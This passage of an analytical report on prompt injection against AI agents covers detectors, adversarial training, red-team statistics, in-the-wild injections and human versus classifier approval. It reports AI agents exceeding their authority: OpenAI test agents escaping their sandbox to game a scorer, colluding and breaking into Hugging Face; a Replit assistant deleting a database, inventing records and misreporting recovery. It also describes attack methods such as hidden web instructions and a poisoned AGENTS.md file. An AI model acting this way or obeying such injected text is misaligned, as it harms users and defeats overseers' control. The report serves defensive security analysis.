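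Attackers make this worse by writing injections that look like routine office messages. One that got past the Protect AI detector presented deleting a file as company policy for rescheduling a meeting. Nasr and colleagues argue that no detector that sees such text out of context could flag it without also flagging much legitimate mail. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, which is reasonable because detectors are easy to add.

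### Training on attacks

Adversarial training tries to make the agent's own model resistant to injections. Developers red-team the model, meaning they attack it to find injections that work, and then fine-tune it on those injections. They hope it will learn to ignore injections in general.

There are two common ways to do the fine-tuning. In supervised training, the model sees a context with an injection and learns to copy what it did when the injection was absent. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task itself and receives a reward

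reward = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if it completed the user's task, A is 1 if it reached the attacker's goal, and both are otherwise 0. The model gets nothing for obeying the attacker, but it also gets nothing for stopping work as soon as a text looks suspicious. The reward does not distinguish these two mistakes, which makes it hard for the model to learn what it did wrong.

He et al. tested whether more successful attacks make better training material. They used two automated red-teaming tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training.

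The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. Its highest hijack rate across the three methods was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The researchers repeated the comparison with supervised training and with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested a third tool of their own, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
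|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

All the numbers come from the same 40 AgentDojo pairs. The researchers picked pairs on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*), so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

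PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 11 and 19 is inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten if the two counts came from separate random samples. Without an attack, the copy that was easier to hijack completed 60.8% of tasks and the other completed 54.6%, so some of the second copy's apparent resistance may have come from doing less.

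The comparison does show that a larger collection of attacks does not guarantee a better defence, probably because the attacks are repetitive. Once a red-teaming tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning its reward by reusing it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure variety in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy the measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

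PIPETTE-Red measures variety in a different way. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and software condenses the descriptions into a list of basic tricks. A second model then grades, from 0 to 1, how well the list explains each new injection. The tool receives an extra reward of

success × (1 − grade)

so it earns most for an attack that both works and uses a new trick. This tool also made the largest collection for Qwen3-4B, with 8,299 injections, yet its attacks produced the best defence in all four comparisons. Size was not what made PISmith's collection less useful.

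The full PIPETTE system also changes how the model learns. The model has to check whether the last text it read contains an instruction, and whether its next action serves the user's request. To address the weakness of a single reward, the system also scores every token the model writes:

token score = log( P(token | told to ignore the injection) / P(token | told to obey it) )

Developers can calculate this score only in training, when they know exactly which text is the injection. A token's score is positive if a warning would make the model favour it, and training makes such tokens more likely. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of tasks without an attack, slightly more than the original model.

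The strongest search attack hijacked an unprotected Qwen3.6-27B on 70% of the 40 pairs, compared with 5% for the PIPETTE version. PIPETTE reduced the rate from 92.5% to 10% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, whose training already included an instruction hierarchy.

These are good results, but the attacks were weaker than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They made at most 250 attempts per pair, used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the injections, and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. As a rough comparison, the same search attack hijacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama with MetaSecAlign in only 12.5% of cases, whereas the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* reached 96% against that defence. The models and tasks were not identical, but PIPETTE's 10% could still rise a long way against a stronger attacker.

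### No successes in 720 attempts

In 2026 Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents with indirect injections. The firm tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were public on 17 July, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic's summary, which Willison quotes, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

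This wording could mean that the three models shared the 720 attempts, but each model almost certainly faced 720. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that the result for Opus 5 covers 72 scenarios with ten runs each, which makes 720 attempts for that model alone. An equal split would also have given each model 240 attempts, which is not a multiple of 72.

Zero successes do not show that the true rate is zero. As in the previous section, n independent attempts with success rate p all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher p would make the result very surprising:

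upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent if the agent tends to do the same thing each time. If all ten always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%. For cases in between, a standard correction replaces 720 with 720 ÷ (1 + 9r), where r is the correlation between runs of one scenario.

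| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Equivalent number of independent attempts | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The test gives no estimate of r because every run ended the same way. In the competition, at least half of the attacks that had worked once against a Claude or GPT model worked again, which suggests that r is well above zero. A bound of 2% to 4% is therefore safer to use than 0.4%. Even at 0.4%, an agent that reads 200 hostile items would have a better than even chance of being hijacked at least once, by the calculation in the previous section.

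All these bounds also assume that the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks an agent will meet, but real attackers look for whatever the sample left out. Willison (2026) reported in August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, which Rehberger claims works 80% of the time. Crosley points out that this attack was not among the 72 scenarios, so the two results do not contradict each other. He adds that Rehberger's samples were small. One variant worked in three of five trials with one configuration and four of five with another.

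The Trajectory Labs result is still impressive. Anthropic could not have trained on scenarios it had never seen, and a weak agent would have failed many of the 720 runs. The result is good evidence that Claude Code resists the kinds of injection a competent tester thinks of in advance, but weak evidence about an attacker who can spend weeks studying the product. Willison wanted more independent confirmation even before Rehberger's attack appeared. He was not sure how any version of auto mode could protect against a malicious software package whose instructions for running its tests include running a second package that steals data.

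### Is 99% a failing grade?

A common saying in computer security is that 99% is a failing grade. If a defence stops 99 attacks in 100, an attacker can still look for the one that works, and software makes it easy to keep trying. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Only What You've Signed Up For* that a single successful attack on an agent may cause substantial harm when the stakes are high.

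The saying applies to problems that have a complete solution. A filter that caught 99% of SQL injections would be a poor product, because parameterised queries stop all of them with little effort. Language models have no equivalent defence against prompt injection. A company that accepts no risk of it has to remove the agent's access to untrusted text or its ability to do harm, and sometimes that means giving up the agent. Otherwise, the company can treat the remaining risk as banks treat card fraud, which they limit and insure against but do not expect to eliminate.

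Some evidence suggests that the remaining risk can be small. In June 2026, Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules, including one against revealing passwords because of anything in an email. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on their success rate is 0.05%. But the challenge involved only one assistant and one secret, and an assistant that ignored all its mail would also have passed. The volume of email also led Google to suspend the assistant's account, so repeated attempts can be easy to notice, unless the attacker practises in private first.

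Whether an attack success rate is acceptable depends on what a hijacked agent can do. Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 hostile items a year and 0.2% of them succeed, the rate reported for Opus 5. The company should expect about 20 hijacks a year. If each one produces a wrong draft that an employee corrects for $50, the yearly cost is $1,000, and few companies would give up a useful agent to save that. If any of the 20 could copy the customer database, a 0.2% success rate is too high.

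## Attacks and failures in deployed systems

The tests in the previous section show how agents respond to hostile text, but not how much of it they encounter or how much harm it has done. Evidence from outside the laboratory falls into four kinds, which news reports often mix together. A researcher's demonstration on a live product shows that an attack is possible. Hostile text on a public web page shows that somebody has attempted an attack. Criminals' tools and campaigns show that somebody expects to profit, and a confirmed loss shows that an attack has hurt someone.

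### Demonstrations on live products

Researchers have broken the security of many deployed products. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. According to the security company Adversa AI, the attacks involved Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors to other services, poisoned memory and browser extensions.

Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in the user's browser, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that the extension never checked whether a click came from the user. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had let Claude act without asking, this happened silently.

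Constantin sees one flaw behind all four attacks, but the forged click differs from a prompt injection. Anthropic had built in the task, so the model did not mistake data for an instruction. Instead, the harness failed to check who had started the task. A model that resisted every injection would still have read the mail. Ordinary code that verifies clicks would prevent the attack.

On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack that did use injected text. Hidden instructions on a web page hijacked five browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, as soon as they visited the page. Callahan reports that some vendors declined to fix the weakness. One reason may be that it is hard to separate from the product's purpose. An ordinary browser stops one website from reading a user's data on another, but an agent that works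 across several sites has to move data between them.

An attacker may need little access to exploit a bank's assistant. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The researchers sent a customer €0.02 with an injection in the transfer description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description and could then deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app.

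This attack only requires the assistant to mislead its user, so it needs no channel for sending data out. It is probably more convincing than a phishing email, because people expect their bank's app to be genuine. But it was only a proof of concept by Blue41, which sells security for agents.

Demonstrations are also a selected sample, because researchers choose promising targets and seldom publish failed attacks. Their results show that a product was vulnerable when it was tested, but not whether anyone else was attacking it.

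### Injections on the open web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion pages. This is the best public evidence of what strangers are trying. Google first searched for common injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious text and whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results by hand.

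The extra steps were necessary because most of the matches were harmless. Research papers, security articles and teaching material about prompt injection all quote examples of it. Among the real injections, Google found several kinds:

| Aim | What Google found |
|---|---|
| Pranks | Hidden instructions to change an assistant's tone |
| Guidance | Requests to add relevant context to a summary |
| Promotion | Instructions to favour one business over others, some apparently written by marketing software |
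| Keeping agents away | Requests not to read the site, and a link to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | A small number of simple attempts, including one that looked like an experiment |
| Destruction | Commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed |

Google found few advanced attacks. Most of the people who wrote these pages had not copied the data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025. They seemed mostly to be individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

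Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They would triple in a year at that rate, but three months is too short to establish a trend. Google gives only the percentage, without the counts needed to judge whether the rise is significant. Chance could easily explain a rise from 50 pages to 66, but not one from 5,000 to 6,600.

The search probably missed the more careful attackers, because it looked for known phrases and an attacker who wants to avoid detection will choose others. The archive leaves out most social media and all email, the easiest way for a stranger to reach Alice. A site can also show its instructions only to certain visitors, as the alphabet website that drew personal details out of Claude did. An archive's crawler would have recorded nothing unusual there. Many of the pages that Google counted, however, may never reach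 an agent that could carry out their commands. The study is therefore good evidence that people are trying injections, but it is a poor guide to how many hostile items a particular agent will read.

The security company Forcepoint also reported both harmless and malicious injections in the same month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes injections on live websites in *Fooling AI Agents*.

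### Attacks on agents and attacks with agents

Some injections now have an obvious financial motive. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) adds that criminals are developing tools for this kind of attack. Neither finding shows that an agent paid anyone.

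TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company Forever Security found an injection on a customer's own computer, in an AGENTS.md file in the downloads folder. Coding agents treat AGENTS.md files as standing instructions. This one looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious package and send away the tokens that keep a user logged in.

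Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and that it reproduced the method on both Codex and Claude Code. It could not establish how the file got there, but assumes that a browser downloaded it from a compromised website. It also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have no bug to fix, because their agents are supposed to follow such files. This is the same difficulty as with the README, except that here the user never asked the agent to follow anything. The case is fairly good evidence that real attackers have begun to target coding agents, but it comes from one vendor and concerns one machine.

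In most of the larger crimes in the news, the criminals run the agents themselves. Straiker, a security startup, reported that a group called CyberCartel had used Claude, Grok and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to attack financial institutions in Latin America. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* describes how the group got past the models' safeguards by claiming to work in a test environment. This was a jailbreak, not a prompt injection, and it did not require the victims to use an agent.

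The scale of that campaign is uncertain. The Tom's Hardware headline says passwords and details were stolen from over 400 institutions. But Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* warns that 400 is the number of targets, not all of which were necessarily breached, and that nobody has independently verified Straiker's findings for all of them. It is safer to describe the 400 institutions as targeted than as breached.

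Two other reports describe actual losses. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* describes how startup founder Colin Parsons found $449 in charges for Anthropic's and OpenAI's services. In December, Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) reported that criminals had used autonomous AI tools to steal 185,000 payment cards. Both reports are about attackers who used AI, and neither is evidence that anyone hijacked a victim's agent.

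A company cannot protect itself from such criminals by making its own agents resistant to injection. The two threats may still be connected, since automation makes attacks take less effort. Google expects more and better injections, both because of this automation and because more capable agents are more valuable targets.

### Many advisories, few recorded losses

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, reviewed the evidence on agents in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the previous year's edition listed plausible threats, while the new one cites catalogued vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings or reports of breaches for nearly every category of risk.

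Coding agents make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. The workflow platform n8n has the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. An advisory announces a flaw, usually so that users can install a fix, and does not mean that anyone exploited it. If many researchers examine a product and its developer publishes what they find, it will have more advisories than an obscure product with worse security.

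The article's evidence does not fully support its headline. The main evidence is that OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agentic risk, but a technique can be relevant to most categories without causing most incidents. Some of the best-documented cases in the review, such as the malicious postmark-mcp package and the LiteLLM compromise, did not require prompt injection.

Two months later, OWASP published a new edition of its list of risks for language-model applications. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. Misinformation, which includes a model's own errors, is among the leading risks by that measure.

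OWASP says few successful injections appear in public databases because companies work hard to prevent them. This is partly right, since Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before anyone is known to have used it. But the count would also be low if few criminals were attempting injections, and OWASP's explanation doesn't rule that out.

Victims may also fail to recognise an injection, because the agent's answer may show no trace of it. Many companies do not know which AI tools their staff use, and IBM data in the June review suggest that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting unapproved ones. The small number of recorded incidents is therefore only weak evidence that little harm has occurred, and it is not evidence of extensive harm.

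The public record contains few confirmed losses from prompt injection, and most evidence of the harm it can do still comes from demonstrations. But people have attempted real attacks, planting injections on public websites and, if Forever Security is right, on at least one customer's computer. Attacks on the software around the model were never mostly demonstrations, and thieves have used conventional methods to steal real credentials.

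Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a major security disaster with coding agents. If that means an attacker hijacking programmers' agents and harming many people, none of these cases qualifies. The LiteLLM compromise was large enough, but the attackers used their own code to steal, not hijacked agents. The AGENTS.md attack involved coding agents but apparently did little harm. If the prediction also covers agents that write and run code to break into other people's systems, he has a good case, although the incident that best supports it had no attacker.

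### Agents that exceed their authority unprompted

Agents can do serious damage even without an attacker. Help Net Security's article on the OWASP review cites the example of a Replit coding assistant that deleted a company's production database in 2025, despite instructions to change nothing. The assistant also made up thousands of records and wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

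In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that agents under test had entered outside systems. The best documented case began in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran without some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and were supposed to have no internet access and, in most cases, no contact with one another. They got onto the internet, communicated with one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

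In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and their task did not include checking OpenAI's own account.

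According to that account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. They later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

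The attack began with a test that the agents could not pass. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI first said they were looking for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

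OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on new models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests.

### Why this was not prompt injection

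The agents attacked Hugging Face while pursuing tasks that OpenAI had the authority to assign, but they used means it had not authorised. No text from an outsider prompted the attack. A filter for hostile text would not have removed the cause, because an agent that never obeyed instructions in outside content could still have tried to cheat.

Something close to injection did help the attack grow. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after noting in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission, although the second had no authority to give it. An agent that ignored such messages might have stopped there, as a few did. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should also help against ordinary injections.

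These agents went wrong without any hostile text, so n and p in the expected-loss formula, which concern such text, don't apply. Once they had gone wrong, the loss depended on the lack of checks (q) and the possible damage (D), as it does after a hijack.

Very little stopped these agents. OpenAI had monitoring software but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In later experiments, ChatGPT's ordinary setup and instructions made the model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test. OpenAI produced both figures itself, after it knew what had happened, so the benefit against an unfamiliar failure could be smaller.

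Copies of the same model also tended to fail together. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Each agent could read what the others had written, so they were not independent.

The case also weakens the assumption that an agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. The agents at OpenAI found other people's credentials and used them to get access that nobody had granted. An attacker who hijacked an equally skilled agent could perhaps do the same. Public products have safeguards that these tests lacked, but a list of a capable enough agent's permissions may still understate D.

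OWASP concludes that containing an agent's own failures and containing an attacker are the same task. This is true of permissions and checks on actions, but not of defences that recognise hostile text, which would not have stopped Replit's assistant from deleting a user's database.

A single incident can also be both a failure and an attack. LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026) describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August, in which an agent went beyond its task during a routine evaluation. The agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer. It also worked out that an AI assistant helped run the project, and wrote text that the assistant could read but humans could not see. This was an indirect prompt injection against the assistant, though no person had told the agent to attack.

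## Approval of actions by people and by classifiers

Many agents ask a person for approval before they do anything risky. In the expected-loss formula, this check lowers q, the chance that nothing stops a harmful action. Meta's Rule of Two also relies on approval, since it lets an agent with all three dangerous properties run if a person approves its actions. The protection depends on what exactly the person approves and whether they check it first.

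### A tool, a call or a plan

Alice can approve her assistant's actions at several levels. If she approves a tool, the assistant may send mail to anyone, with any content. If she approves a call, it may send one specific text to one address. If she approves a plan, it may read Bob's message, look up the workshop and reply to him without showing her the individual calls.

People seem to read plans more carefully than calls. Users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some users may have rejected plans because they preferred a different approach. Plans also leave gaps. For example, Alice's assistant cannot name the venue's web page before it has found the address. If the assistant makes its plan after reading a stranger's text, the stranger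 may have shaped the plan.

Dongol uses two examples to show why approving a tool is weaker than approving a call. In both, the agent repeatedly reads an email, receives an approved reply from Alice, and sends it. Its memory also holds private data that the plan never sends. Each approval permits one use of the Send tool.

In Tool Approval, the runtime monitor checks only whether Alice has approved a use of Send. After Alice approves her reply, but before the plan sends it, the model follows an instruction in an attacker's email to send the private data. The monitor finds an unused approval and allows the call, so the attacker receives the data. The monitor then blocks Alice's own reply because the injected call has used up her approval.

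In Call Approval, the monitor also compares the arguments, so an injected call succeeds only if it sends exactly the reply Alice approved. Dongol proves that this prevents the leak to an attacker who sees the contents and order of the messages. The proof covers any injection that calls Send, provided the model eventually stops following injections. The agent sends only approved replies, and eventually sends all of them.

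An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data match the approved reply. Suppose the injected call tries to send the data. If they match the reply, the monitor allows the call and the reply leaves one step early. If they differ, the monitor blocks the call and the reply leaves on schedule. This is useless to an attacker who wants a long contract, because the contract will never match the reply. But if the private data are a "yes" or a "no", and the attacker has asked Alice a question to which she will answer "yes", the timing reveals which it is.

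The proof assumes that Alice approves only what she wants to send, but real confirmation windows can make that hard. When Invariant Labs attacked Cursor, the window left out most of the call's arguments, including the stolen key, so the user was in effect approving the tool rather than the specific call.

### A harmless call that completes a forbidden task

Even showing an approver a call's complete arguments may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all correct, but the call is wrong because of where the file's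 contents came from several steps earlier.

The researchers had 80 volunteers judge such requests, 20 with each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests violated the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
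| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, reviewers using the last interface saw a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. A separate program derived this from its own record of the agent's calls, so the agent could not misdescribe what it had done. The statement's advantage over the log is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. There is stronger evidence that reviewers need more than a short description. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with the statement and 7 of 30 with the log.

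These volunteers only had to review requests, and half of the requests were bad, whereas an ordinary user has other work and almost every request is fine. Careful review also takes longer. At the median speeds in the table, 100 decisions a day would take 64 minutes with the full log, compared with 27 minutes with the short description.

### How consent becomes a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when the article was published in March, and 97% by August.

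A high approval rate doesn't prove that a user is careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of commands. A user who approves everything without looking is also right 999 times, finishes sooner, and may never find out about the one mistake, so experience gives them no reason to start checking.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied how this develops in a related task, the review of agent-written code. Across 11,429 reviews by 400 people, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while the effort they put into detailed comments fell by 22%. The changes had not become smaller, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents were reliable, but a reviewer who comments less because earlier changes were good is less likely to catch a bad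 one.

Some users stop reviewing actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For example, approving a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like routine installation, authorises everything in the script.

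Many Claude Code users also avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of its command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. Without an automatic check, many users would in practice have had no check on the agent's actions.

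### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's answer is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran.

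Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. This means 110 commands got past both. Requiring the tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

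Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and published the result in the article announcing that the product would become the default. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so developers working on real projects may be more careful, although people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care too. Because the dangerous command was substituted into the session, a classifier that checks whether actions fit the user's request could probably catch it more easily. An injected command that appears to belong to the task would be harder to catch.

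The published comparison gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic had earlier reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions.

Its other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, also attacked the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of Apollo's attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

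On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's current documentation, lists it as the starting mode for terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan in recent versions. Users can still choose manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems.

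### Tests by outsiders

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the first independent evaluation, carried out in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which systems the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. For instance, a user might ask an agent to clear out old servers without listing them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that, in that evaluation, the classifier missed up to 81% of the actions it should have stopped and never checked 36.8% of actions.

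Anthropic's own figure was a 17% miss rate on 52 actions in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Both results predate the August version, so they are weak evidence of its current accuracy. But the gap between them suggests that the classifier's performance depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what is allowed, for example by specifying which servers count as old.

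Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he worries more about injections than about accidents. In his example, a software package's test instructions install a second, malicious package. The installation command looks like many legitimate ones, and the harm is in code that neither the user nor the classifier has read, as with the setup script. A classifier could block every unfamiliar package, but programmers install unfamiliar packages all the time.

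His example was hypothetical, but a working attack on auto mode followed within three weeks. Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), describes it in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Claude was asked to summarise a website and, in most of a small number of trials, ended up running Rehberger's code on the user's machine. The website made the harmful route look like a sensible way to finish the task, without telling Claude to run hostile code. Claude refused one suspicious program along the way. Rehberger was testing whether the Trajectory Labs result, in which no attack succeeded against auto mode, would hold against a targeted attack. He concludes that auto mode is no substitute for running an agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it.

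### When a check only moves responsibility

A classifier that reviews an agent's actions can pass doubtful cases on to the user, who must then decide. Yan (2026) tested this situation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. No attacker was involved, but seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages.

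People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. In a second group, a model allowed harmless actions itself and referred the rest to the user, which cut the prompts from 18 to 10. The model referred all seven excessive actions, but users blocked only 53.9% of them. Fewer prompts had not made people noticeably stricter. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked the fewest, about 40%. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", and 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead did so because the user approved them when asked.

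Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as excessive because nobody had requested it. But 43% of the second group let it read their private messages. The model had identified the right actions, but this only triggered a request for approval, which people often granted.

People did far better in Yan's study than the 13.6% in Anthropic's. The tasks are too different to compare directly. Yan's participants saw a few plain descriptions of actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw commands, sometimes after dozens of earlier prompts. A person's approval helps most when prompts are rare and show the facts that distinguish a good action from a bad one. The harness must also do only what the person saw when approving. A classifier suits the frequent decisions that wear people down, provided that the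 danger is visible in what it reviews. Both the classifier and the user may miss a malicious package if the command that installs it looks ordinary.

Alice's assistant could ask her before writing to an address she has never used, and show her the address, the text and the files it drew on. She would see this prompt perhaps once a week and would usually know the answer. If it asked before opening each web page, she would see dozens of unfamiliar addresses a day and have no good way to judge them. She would soon allow them all, and after a theft the log would show that she had given permission.

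## What a secure design requires

Alice and a classifier can both misjudge a tool call, so a safer assistant would depend less on judgement. A system is secure by design if its structure preserves stated security properties even when the model behaves as badly as it can. The designer assumes some injection will eventually work and builds the software so that a hijacked model can do little harm.

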